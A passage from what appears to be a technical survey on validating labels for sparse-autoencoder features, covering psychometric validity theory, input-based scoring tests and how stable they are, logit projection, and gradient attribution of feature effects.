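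The formula can also be used to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. For deception in the first table, dividing 0.60 by $\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.70}$ gives 0.76. In the second table, the same correction raises 0.12 only to 0.15, so noise cannot explain the disagreement there.

The correction requires accurate estimates of reliability. If a researcher reruns the same judge on the same excerpts, she may get nearly identical scores, but she hasn't measured how much the scores would change with different excerpts. She would then overestimate the reliability and correct too little. If the two tests share errors, as they may when one model judges both, the observed correlation can be too high instead of too low.

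### Messick, Kane and Borsboom

By the 1980s, psychologists had many kinds of validity evidence and disagreed about how they fit together. In 1983, Susan Embretson distinguished construct representation, which concerns the processes that produce a score, from nomothetic span, which concerns what the score predicts or correlates with. An arithmetic test might predict exam results very well even if half of the pupils' errors come from misreading the questions. The usual input test of a label provides evidence of nomothetic span. It shows that a feature's activation correlates with a certain sort of text, but not how the model computes that activation.

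Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), treated validity as one overall judgement about how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores and the actions people base on it. The evidence can concern a test's content, the processes behind the answers, how scores combine, how far the results generalise, relations with other measures, and the consequences of using the test. Messick did not require every kind, but he wanted a defence of any omission. He also wrote that a measure can go wrong by leaving out part of the construct or by picking up something irrelevant to it. A "deception" feature that is active only on swindles would have the first fault, because it would miss most lies, and one that is also active on formal prose would have the second.

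Michael Kane made validation more manageable in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) by tying the evidence a researcher needs to the interpretation she proposes. She first sets out the steps that lead from the score to her conclusion, then tests the doubtful ones. For a monitor built on a "deception" feature, she might reason that the feature is active on known lies in a test set, that it will also be active on other lies, that it will be active when the model itself lies, and that an alarm therefore justifies blocking the model's answer. If she only wants to find stories about swindlers, she needs evidence for only the first two steps.

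Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, rejected much of this. In their view, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. Validity is then a property of the test itself, which either has it or doesn't, however uncertain the evidence. Correlations can't show whether a test is valid. A microphone that measures the loudness of thunder does not measure the brightness of lightning, even if the two are closely correlated.

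The three accounts conflict in the following hypothetical case. A feature is active on stiff, formal prose, and a company finds that it picks out deceptive emails in its archive because the people who wrote them happened to write that way.

- For Kane, "this feature flags deceptive emails in this archive" could be a valid interpretation, while "this feature detects deception" would need evidence that doesn't exist.
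- Messick would largely agree, since he accepts that an irrelevant influence on the scores can count as relevant when prediction is the only aim. But he would also look at the consequences, such as suspicion falling on honest employees who write formally.
- For Borsboom and colleagues, the feature is not a valid measure of deception in this archive or anywhere else. If someone turned an honest email into a lie and kept the style, the activation would not change.

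Messick and Kane differ less, mainly over how to decide what to check. Kane bases this on the argument, while Messick worried that the argument might have gaps. His example was Kane's analysis of a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. The analysis covers seven assumptions but does not examine whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others. Label scores raise the same issue, because a label that fits the strongest activations but fails on the weaker ones can still have a good average score.

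The deeper disagreement is about whether the attribute has to exist. Messick, as Hathcoat quotes him, held that there are "useful constructs having no counterpart in reality". On this view, "deception" could usefully summarize what a feature does even if nothing in the model corresponds to deception. Borsboom and colleagues hold that a measure can't be valid unless the attribute exists. This condition is easy to meet for labels that describe texts, because some texts do contain lies, but much harder to meet for labels that describe the model. Lin (2027) makes a similar point in *From Prompts to Constructs* about psychological tests given to language models. A model may agree with "I worry about the future", but human anxiety presupposes things like a lasting self, which nobody has established in these models.

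Some psychologists think the trouble comes from using one word for two questions. Cizek (2015), in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, wants to separate support for what a score means from support for a particular use of it. Shepard (2016) prefers to keep them together because people design tests for a purpose. Shepard also thinks Kane's approach answers the complaint that the broad definition is unworkable.

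Which standard fits a feature label depends on the label's wording. A reader who sees the single word "deception" will probably assume that deception causes the feature to activate, so Borsboom and colleagues' standard fits. If the label is "flags deceptive emails in this archive", Kane's approach fits better, and nobody needs to establish whether deception causes the activation until someone wants to use the feature elsewhere.

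### The Mechanistic Validity project

The Mechanistic Validity project (May 2026) applies ideas of this kind to interpretability. It is a checklist for claims that a component of a model carries out a certain computation, and it offers no new experiments. Under the checklist, a claim is only as strong as its weakest part. *The Five Validity Types* sets out the parts, and the project's *Case Study* applies them to SAE features as a class.

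| Type of validity | What it concerns | Main gaps for a typical SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Whether the claimed entity is a coherent concept | Few tests against similar concepts or by a second method |
| Measurement | Whether the instrument is trustworthy | Different training runs produce different features |
| Internal | Whether the component really does the computation | Ablation and steering evidence only for strong features |
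| External | Whether the result holds in other conditions | Little evidence on side effects or other kinds of prompt |
| Interpretive | Whether the evidence justifies the description | Rival labels not ruled out |

The case study rates the evidence as weak on all five. Its overall grade is "Proposed to Causally suggestive", which covers the lowest two of five grades. Most features stay at "Proposed", while the best ones, which recur across training runs and respond to steering, come close to "Causally suggestive". The grading is strict, and by the project's own account no published interpretability paper has reached the top grade.

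Its most serious criticism is circularity. Suppose an explainer model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature "deception". Those texts cannot confirm the label, because the explainer chose it to fit them. A real test would need a prediction that could fail, for example that steering with the feature increases deceptive output, or that the feature does not activate on sarcasm and fiction.

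The charge of circularity applies to those texts but not to all input evidence. Paulo and colleagues, for example, score labels on new excerpts, which is not circular. The test is still narrow, because it and the label both rely on the feature's activations on similar text. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between very similar methods as reliability and agreement between very different methods as validity, so this test is closer to reliability than to validity.

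The low verdict also needs some qualification, because the case study describes many tests as rare or missing without reporting how many studies or features those judgements are based on. And it grades an ambitious claim, that SAE features are real units that the model uses when it runs. The weakest-part rule therefore suits labels used to explain a model's behaviour, but not labels offered only for finding texts.

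### Where features differ from people

Psychologists can rarely change an attribute directly. They can frighten students or coach them, but they cannot set one student's anxiety to a chosen level without changing anything else. Cronbach and Meehl valued experiments highly where they were possible, as did Messick. One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples resembles an ablation. Patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on a maze test but no worse on ordinary verbal tests, and the maze test's inventor took this as evidence that it measured the ability to plan.

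Such experiments are routine with a language model. A researcher can set a feature to any value, run the same prompt again and compare the outputs, without the first run affecting the second. She therefore has much less justification than a psychologist for relying on correlations.

But editing a feature, or steering, tests only the path from the feature to the output, so it does not test every label. For a detection label, Borsboom and colleagues' condition concerns the path from the text to the activation. The matching experiment is to edit the text and see whether the activation changes. For instance, an experimenter could make a true statement false while changing as little else as possible. Steering a feature far above its normal activation may also have effects that normal activation does not, just as a large dose of a drug may have effects that a normal dose does not. According to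 the case study, experimenters often hold features at five to ten times their typical activation.

The other difference, which counts against features, is that a person exists before the psychologist tests them, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces the list of features that the researcher then labels. A second training run may produce a different list. The case study reports low overlap between two such lists for most features, and concludes that the instrument creates what it measures.

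Once training is over, a feature's encoder weights and decoder direction are fixed, so which texts activate it and what happens when someone amplifies it are matters of fact. A label can still be right or wrong about those facts, wherever the feature came from. The training run does put in doubt the further claim that the model itself uses these features as units of computation. This doubt applies less to neurons, since they are part of the model before anyone studies it.

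Psychology has a close parallel in factor analysis, which statistically reduces the answers to many test questions to a few underlying factors. Some psychologists regard the factors as real dimensions of the mind, while others see them as a convenient way to summarise the answers. Cronbach and Meehl accepted both views but thought the first carried a much heavier burden of proof. Similarly, a researcher can use an SAE feature as a convenient unit and label it accurately, but if she claims that the model itself uses that unit, she needs evidence that does not depend on one run of the autoencoder.

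## Testing a label on inputs: simulation, detection and fuzzing

In an input test, a scorer, usually a language model, uses the label to predict where the feature is active. The tests differ in which texts the scorer gets and what it has to predict, and the same label can pass one test and fail another.

### Simulation

Simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023, has four steps:

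1. The researcher runs the original model on some texts and records the feature's activation on every token.
2. She gives the scorer the label and the same texts without the activations.
3. The scorer predicts the activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. She computes the correlation between the real and predicted activations.

If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$ and $s_i$ is the prediction, the simulation score is the Pearson correlation

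$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}.$$

A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose that the label is "years" and that the feature's activations on the four tokens of "born in May 2000" are 0, 0, 0 and 8. If the scorer predicts 0, 0, 2 and 10, the score is 0.98 even though two of the predictions are too high, because correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions and not on their overall scale. If the scorer instead predicts 10 on "May" and 0 elsewhere, the score is −0.33, even though the predicted peak is only one token early.

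### Detection, fuzzing and purity

An SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, so Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly help predict whether the feature is active at all. In their detection test, the scorer reads five short texts at a time and marks each 1 if it fits the label or 0 if it doesn't. They used 100 texts that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't, so a scorer that guesses gets about half of them right.

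Fuzzing is a similar test for single tokens. The researcher puts markers around some tokens in each text, and the scorer judges whether all the marked tokens fit the label. In one example in the prompt, the label is about positions in American football. Markers around "tight end" are correct, while markers around "about" and "men" in a sentence on line coaches are not.

Purity starts from the concept instead. A scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the concept, from 0 to 2, and the researcher discards the unclear cases. She then sorts the remaining texts by the feature's activation, strongest first. For each text that expresses the concept, she calculates the share of texts up to and including that one that express it. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first, second and fourth of four texts express the concept, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and purity is 0.92. If only the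 first text doesn't express it, purity is 0.64.

The same label can score very differently on these tests. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B with a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the scorer could tell that a marked "is" fits, but only 0.43 on detection, because the label is vague about which texts contain the right kind of verb. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer could recognise a marked address but could not predict which parts of it would activate the feature.

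Across 800 labels, fuzzing correlated 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, while simulation and detection correlated only 0.44 with each other. Fuzzing resembles simulation because both depend on finding the right tokens. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one test.

They also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels on a total of 700 texts. The raters chose between four options, from a label unrelated to the text to one that describes the tokens' activation. Fuzzing scores agreed best with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. These figures suggest that fuzzing and detection, which take less compute, lose little compared with simulation. They are weaker evidence that any of the tests penalises overly broad labels, because the raters judged how well a label fits a given text, and a label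 that fits far too many texts can still get a high rating.

Simulation costs much more than the other two. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

| Test | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

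The cheaper form of simulation takes its predictions for all tokens from the scorer's internal probabilities, which the providers of the leading closed models did not make available. Even detection cost nearly $6,000 per million features, compared with $200 for writing the labels. This expense is one reason to test a label on only a few texts, but a small test can miss serious errors.

### Why random texts hide labels that are too broad

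Researchers usually compute simulation scores on a mixture of texts, half of them chosen because they activate the feature most strongly and half at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* shows what can go wrong. Imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is false. A tester picks five top-activating texts, all of which contain "2000", and five random ones. The scorer predicts activations on "2000" and nowhere else, so the label gets a perfect score unless one of the random texts happens to contain "2001". If 0.1% of texts contain it, the probability of that is

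$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.005,$$

or about 0.5%. With 100 random texts it is still under 10%, and the tester would need about 700 for an even chance. Detection has the same weakness if the non-activating texts are random. Even if one of them did contain "2001", it would cost the label only one error in 200 answers.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether scores fall when a label is too broad or too narrow. They started with the set of texts that fit the correct concept for a neuron. To imitate a label that is too broad, they added random texts until the set had doubled. To imitate one that is too narrow, they removed half of the original set at random. A sound score should fall in both cases. They applied both checks to 18 scores on vision and language models, and only five met the passing standard of falling noticeably for more than 90% of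 neurons.

Simulation's correlation was one of the five, but only when the texts were a uniform random sample. With half top-activating and half random texts, making the label too broad lowered the correlation for only about 60% of the neurons. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well each score picks out the right label for neurons whose function is already known. Correlation was the best of the scores on uniform samples, at 0.88 out of 1, but reached only 0.66 on the mixed ones.

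Another score that failed is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating text ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. Many researchers report detection and fuzzing results this way. Suppose a feature is active on 0.1% of texts, and its label fits all of those plus an equal number of others. The label wrongly matches only about one in a thousand non-activating texts, so the AUC is 0.9995. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of label-matching texts that activate the feature and the share of activating texts that match the label, is 0.67. The AUC stays high because the wrong matches are few compared with the non-activating texts that the label correctly excludes.

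Uniform sampling is seldom practical for SAE features. If a feature is active on one text in a thousand, a sample of a thousand texts will contain about one that activates it. A tester can instead write texts that fit the label to check whether it is too broad. These texts can't show what else activates the feature, so she also needs activating texts that she found without using the label.

### The 2023 test on GPT-2's neurons

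The researchers who devised the "2000 and 2001" example ran a test of this kind on GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the label.

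On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the examples that fit its label, and the label covered 50% of the examples on which the neuron was active. The mean F1 score was 0.56, while labels assigned to random neurons scored 0. The labels carried information, but far less than one might expect from a simulation score of 0.8. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to the mixed sampling. Many labels were too broad. A neuron labeled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003, and one whose label mentions the names of scientists was active on "Einstein" but not on "Stephen Hawking".

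Among these 300 neurons, the F1 score had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label. However, all the neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weaker within such a narrow range. A label scoring 0.9 may still be better than one scoring 0.2. The test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero, and it used neurons from an old model, which are harder to label than SAE features. But the sampling problem is worse for SAE features, because they are active on so little text.

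### How stable the scores are

A label's score should not depend on which suitable texts the tester happens to pick. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested this in July 2026 on SAE features from two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger, multilingual Apertus-8B. They aimed for about 250 active features in each experiment and scored them by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Google's Gemini Flash was always the scorer. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

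- **Corpus:** they took the texts from the Pile (a mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained), from C4 (web pages), from Wikipedia or from computer code.
- **Draw:** they took ten texts at random from each feature's 100 most strongly activating ones, and repeated this five times.
- **Explainer:** either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the label.
- **Paraphrase:** they scored the original label and three rewordings of it on the same texts.

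They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score when the procedure changes. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor and values of 0.75 or more as good. In each cell of the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

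| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a label hardly affected its simulation score, but a new draw of texts changed the scores so much that they measured almost nothing stable about individual features. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict. The clearest case is a Pythia feature whose label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, was nearly the same in all five draws. Its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while its detection score was 0.65 every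 time. Since the label barely changed, the variation in simulation scores must come from the evaluation texts or the scoring.

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three kinds of SAE. For every score and both models, the kind of SAE accounted for less of the variation than the four procedural choices together. One paper may therefore report better scores for its SAE than another paper does because it tested the labels differently.

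The table's results may not hold for the tests in general. A low ICC can mean that each feature's score varies a lot between draws, or only that the features' scores are close together. If a feature's score typically varies by 0.10 from one draw to the next, the ICC is 0.9 when features typically differ by 0.30, but 0.2 when they differ by only 0.05. Detection scores were that close together in the draw experiment, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. Each score came from at most ten activating and ten non-activating texts, so one changed answer could move it by 0.05, as much as the typical difference between features. A test with 200 texts, like Paulo and colleagues', should be more reliable.

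Fuzzing scores averaged between 0.51 and 0.57 in almost every condition, where 0.5 is chance, which left little to measure reliably. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores had a median of 0.76, so the low ICCs for fuzzing may be specific to this set-up.

In the draw experiment, the average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, although luck with individual texts should roughly cancel out over more than 200 features. Each of the five draws also had nearly the same average on Apertus as on Pythia, even though Apertus is a different model with different features. This suggests that something common to all the features changed from draw to draw, such as how the evaluation texts were chosen or arranged. Such a shift lowers the ICC even if the ranking of features stays the same. The ranking changed too, so the shift can't be the whole explanation, but the instability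 may come partly from this experiment rather than from simulation in general.

The comparison between draws and paraphrases is also slightly confounded. Each new draw also produced a new label, while the paraphrases shared one set of evaluation texts. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could make them look more alike than they are. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them for Pythia instead, the ICC was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection, but purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46. The published simulation prompt asks for one prediction per text, while standard simulation asks for one per token.

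Scores may rightly vary across corpora, since a feature can be easy to describe on web pages and barely active in computer code. Large variation across draws from the same corpus is harder to justify. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test on several draws before interpreting a score. Repetition is especially important when comparing input scores with output scores, because an unreliable score weakens any correlation with another measure, as the attenuation formula shows.

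### Labels that fit too much and features that miss too much

Even when scores are perfectly stable, a vague label can score well. Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random non-activating texts are mostly about unrelated topics. A scorer could separate texts about tight ends from texts about tax law using only a label like "sport". Paulo and colleagues suggest taking the non-activating texts from features with similar decoder directions instead. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels were not enough to distinguish such neighbouring features.

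A label may also fit features unrelated to the one it was written for. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a check by McCann (2026) for this problem, which they call descriptive collision. If "formal or technical documents" fits fifty unrelated features about equally well, it is a poor guide to any of them, even if it scores highly on each. An ordinary input test can't reveal this because it scores each label against one feature at a time.

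The opposite failure is a feature that fails to activate on texts its label covers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new texts that activated the feature, which they call its sensitivity. Of the features they tested in a million-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

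To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, human annotators compared texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it, so poor imitation does not explain most of the failures.

The 82 features are only 6% of the high scorers, so most features with good scores did respond to similar texts. However, Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often became inactive when the text was shortened, which removed nearly four fifths of the 10,000 sampled. They also found that sensitivity falls, on average, as SAEs get larger. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive on texts about algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature is active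 instead. A "harmful requests" feature with this fault would miss some harmful requests, and someone who looked only at its activating texts would not notice.

A label can score badly because it is wrong or because the feature has no clear pattern, and testing the feature without a label also helps to tell which. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested whether people could pick out the one text in five that didn't activate a feature. The human judges, who were the two researchers themselves, succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on the same 105 features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. If people can easily find the odd text but the label scores badly, the label is probably wrong. If they can't find it, a better explainer is unlikely to help.

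High scores may not depend on the model having learned anything. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Heap and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs on trained models with SAEs on models with random weights and found similar overall scores in several settings. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on that word, and a label naming the word would be accurate. The result therefore doesn't refute detection claims, but it means that a high average score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned to compute.

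As a different control, Paulo and colleagues kept the trained model but left the SAE untrained. The median detection score was 0.54, compared with 0.74 for a trained SAE. Training the SAE therefore makes its features easier to label, which is compatible with Heap and colleagues' finding about the underlying model.

### What a high input score supports

A high score on new texts supports a detection claim about texts like those in the test. The strength of that claim depends on the non-activating texts in the test. Suppose a feature is active on one text in a thousand, and a scorer using the label accepts 95% of the activating texts and rejects 95% of the others, which would be an excellent detection score. In a million texts, the scorer would accept 950 of the 1,000 that activate the feature, but also 49,950 that don't. Fewer than 2% of the texts it accepts as fitting the label would activate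 the feature. The score supports the claim that texts that activate this feature are usually about X, but not that texts about X usually activate it.

A feature's label can also depend on the corpus. One Apertus feature in van der Ben and colleagues' study received a different label from each of four corpora: headings and introductory sections, physical properties of objects, attributions of statements or beliefs, and assembly language code. All four labels had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Each may fairly summarize the feature's activity in one corpus, but someone who saw only one label and its respectable score would have had no reason to suspect the other three.

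Input scores don't directly measure what a feature does to the model's output. Oikarinen and colleagues show that nearly all these scores can be calculated from two lists of numbers, one for how active the feature is on each text or token and one for how well the label fits that text or token. Neither list includes the feature's decoder direction. If someone replaced that direction with a random other feature's after recording the activations, the feature would have a different effect on the model, but its input scores would stay the same.

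## Estimating a feature's effect from logits and gradients

A researcher can estimate a feature's effect on the output from the model's weights alone, or from the weights and a set of prompts, without running an experiment that changes activations. Both estimates take little enough compute to run for every feature in a large dictionary.

### Logit projection

Logit projection treats a feature's decoder direction $d_i$ as if it were the final residual stream, rescaling it and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix:

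$$w_i = \mathrm{Norm}(d_i)\,W_U.$$

The result has one number for each token, high for the tokens the feature directly promotes and low for those it suppresses. Researchers call this the logit lens when they apply it to a whole activation vector. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) applies it to SAE features and describes each feature by the spread, skewness and kurtosis of its numbers. A feature that strongly promotes a few tokens and barely affects the others has high skewness.

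The lists are often easy to read. For one feature in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, Liu and Deng found "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among the top ten tokens. Another feature's list includes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust", which suggests a topic but doesn't show whether the feature makes the model more trusting.

A feature's weak activations may matter little because probabilities depend on exponentials of logits. Suppose each unit of activation raises the logit of token A by 0.5 more than that of token B, and the rescaling stays fixed. An activation of $z$ then multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{0.5z}$, which is about 2.7 for an activation of 2 and about 148 for an activation of 10. A label that fits only the strongest activations may therefore cover most of a feature's direct effect, even if it misses most of the texts on which the feature is active.

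### What the projection leaves out

Logit projection includes only the feature's direct path to the output. It leaves out everything later layers do with the feature, and it gives the same list of tokens for every text. The omission may be small for features in the last few layers, but it can make the list misleading for features in earlier layers.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model whose top five tokens are all spellings of "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" over and over, apparently because the feature caused the later layers to predict what usually follows "primary", as if that word had just occurred.

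The projection probably finds "primary" because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to score possible output tokens. An early feature that responds to the word "primary" can point in that word's direction, so the word appears in its list whether or not the feature promotes it. A coherent list from an early layer of such a model is therefore weak evidence about the feature's effect on output. In Llama 3.1 8B, which uses separate matrices, Liu and Deng found almost no early features with coherent lists. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that the projection assumes vectors from the middle of the model are in the same space as the output vocabulary.

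A list with no pattern is just as hard to interpret, because later layers may depend on a feature that promotes no particular word, such as one that tracks position.

### Weight-based explanations

In work first posted in January 2026, Liu and Deng extend the projection to other parts of the model, using no texts and no explainer model. Besides comparing the feature's decoder weights with the unembedding matrix, they compare its encoder weights with the embedding matrix, which shows the tokens that tend to activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had tried similar pairings and kept only the decoder with the unembedding matrix. But they chose it based on how well the resulting labels predicted the feature's activations, which is an input test.

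Liu and Deng counted a feature as having a clear token meaning if its top ten tokens were spelled alike and had similar embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma 2 models met these criteria for output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, that share rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last, while the share that met them for input tokens started high and then fell. This pattern across layers is much more stable than the overall shares, which depend on the cut-offs because the measures have no natural break. Half of the Gemma features pass with looser cut-offs, and a tenth pass with stricter ones.

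Liu and Deng then checked the output lists by ablation. Ablating a feature that had passed changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Ablating a comparison feature that was active at the same position but had no clear token meaning changed the same token's logit by at most about 0.13. This is good evidence that the lists identify tokens the feature affects, but it is weaker than it looks because they matched the two features on the length of their decoder vectors but not on how active they were, and tested each passing feature on the text that activates it most. They also measured only the size of the change, not its direction, so the result does not show that the feature promotes the token.

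The most useful addition concerns features that act on other parts of the model. In an attention head, each token position sends out a query, which is matched against the keys of earlier positions to decide where the head should take information from. Liu and Deng project a feature's decoder direction through the query and key weights of the next layer. For head $h$, the match between feature $i$ as a query and feature $j$ as a key is

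$$s^{(h)}_{ij} = \frac{q^{(h)}_i \cdot k^{(h)}_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}},$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, ten keys would receive over 95% of its attention. By this definition 54% of features in Gemma 2 9B are query specialists, compared with 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating a specialist changed the head's attention more than ablating a comparison feature did in 93% to 100% of pairs.

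The weights can show that a feature such as "grammatical subject" changes where an attention head attends, even if the feature's token list is meaningless. This partly answers the objection that output tests are unfair to features that may act only through later layers. But the weights don't show what kind of information the head picks out, so the finding is hard to turn into a label.

The method also has limitations, one of which is that it covers only the next layer. Another is that it treats every feature in the dictionary as competing for attention at once, although only a small fraction are active on any real text. It also rescales each decoder direction separately, whereas the model rescales the whole residual stream. Liu and Deng showed that the ranking of features hardly changes if they skip the rescaling, but they did not compare their rescaling with the model's rescaling on actual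 text.

### Gradient attribution

A researcher has to run the model on a prompt to include the later layers and the context. Let $H$ be the activations at one layer and $F(H)$ some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of the answer "Turkish". An intervention changes $H$ to $H + \Delta(H)$, where $\Delta(H)$ is a fixed multiple of the feature's decoder direction $d_i$ for steering and $-z_i d_i$ at each token for ablation, which removes the feature's contribution there.

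The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast $F$ would change if each number in $H$ increased slightly. Multiplying these slopes by the edit and adding up the products gives a straight-line estimate of the edit's effect on that prompt. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), Guo, Li and Chen call the average over prompts the intervention attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\right].$$

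Suppose a feature has an activation of 4 on one token and is inactive elsewhere, and each unit added along the feature's decoder direction at that token raises $F$ by 0.05. The estimated effect of ablating the feature is $-4 \times 0.05 = -0.2$. A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the slope of $F$ with respect to every entry of $H$ at every token. One pass per prompt is enough to estimate the effect of ablating each of thousands of features, whereas ablating them would take a separate run for each. Researchers have used this shortcut, called attribution patching, since 2023.

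Direct logit attribution is narrower than gradient attribution. It multiplies what a component wrote on a particular prompt by the unembedding matrix, so the result depends on the prompt but includes only the component's direct effect on the logits. For example, a "grammatical subject" feature might not affect the logit of "waves" directly, but might raise it by helping a later attention head find a singular subject. The feature would then have zero direct logit attribution for "waves" but nonzero gradient attribution, because the gradient runs back through the attention head.

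In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ranking features by gradient times activation with ranking them by activation alone. They used questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly. The model still gave exactly the right answer 92% of the time after they ablated the ten features that were most active on average, but only 51% of the time after they ablated the ten that scored highest on gradient times activation. A feature's activation on a prompt is evidently a poor guide to how much the answer depends on that feature.

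Gradient attribution is an estimate, accurate only where the model's response is nearly linear. If a later layer is saturated, the slope can be almost zero even though removing the feature would have a large effect. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a correction that also accounts for how the slope changes. The estimate also depends on the chosen output. A feature may have no effect on the log-probability of "Turkish" but a large effect on the model's tone.

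### Why activation data don't fix the effect

Researchers usually find features by looking for activations that vary with some behaviour, then steer or ablate those features to change the behaviour. Guo and colleagues proved that observing activations does not, in general, determine what steering or ablation will do, even if we also observe the model's output on every prompt.

For example, suppose a model's activations are two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, that are equal on every text anyone has collected. One possible model outputs $h_2$ and another outputs $h_1$.

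| Activations $(h_1, h_2)$ | If the output is $h_2$ | If the output is $h_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Observed: (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Observed: (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Observed: (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| After adding 1 to $h_1$ alone: (4, 3) | 3 | 4 |

The observed rows are the same for both models, so any score computed from them is the same too. In both models, $h_1$ correlates perfectly with the output. But editing $h_1$ has no effect on the output in the first model, while $h_1$ determines the whole output in the second.

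Nor are these the only two possibilities. For any number $t$, the function

$$F_t(h) = h_2 + t\,(h_1 - h_2)$$

matches the observed data, because the second term is zero whenever $h_1 = h_2$. Adding 1 to $h_1$ changes the output by $t$, which could be 100 or −5. The data therefore don't determine even whether the effect is positive or negative. Adding 1 to both numbers is different. That edit keeps them equal, stays within the variation the data contain, and changes the output by 1 whatever $t$ is.

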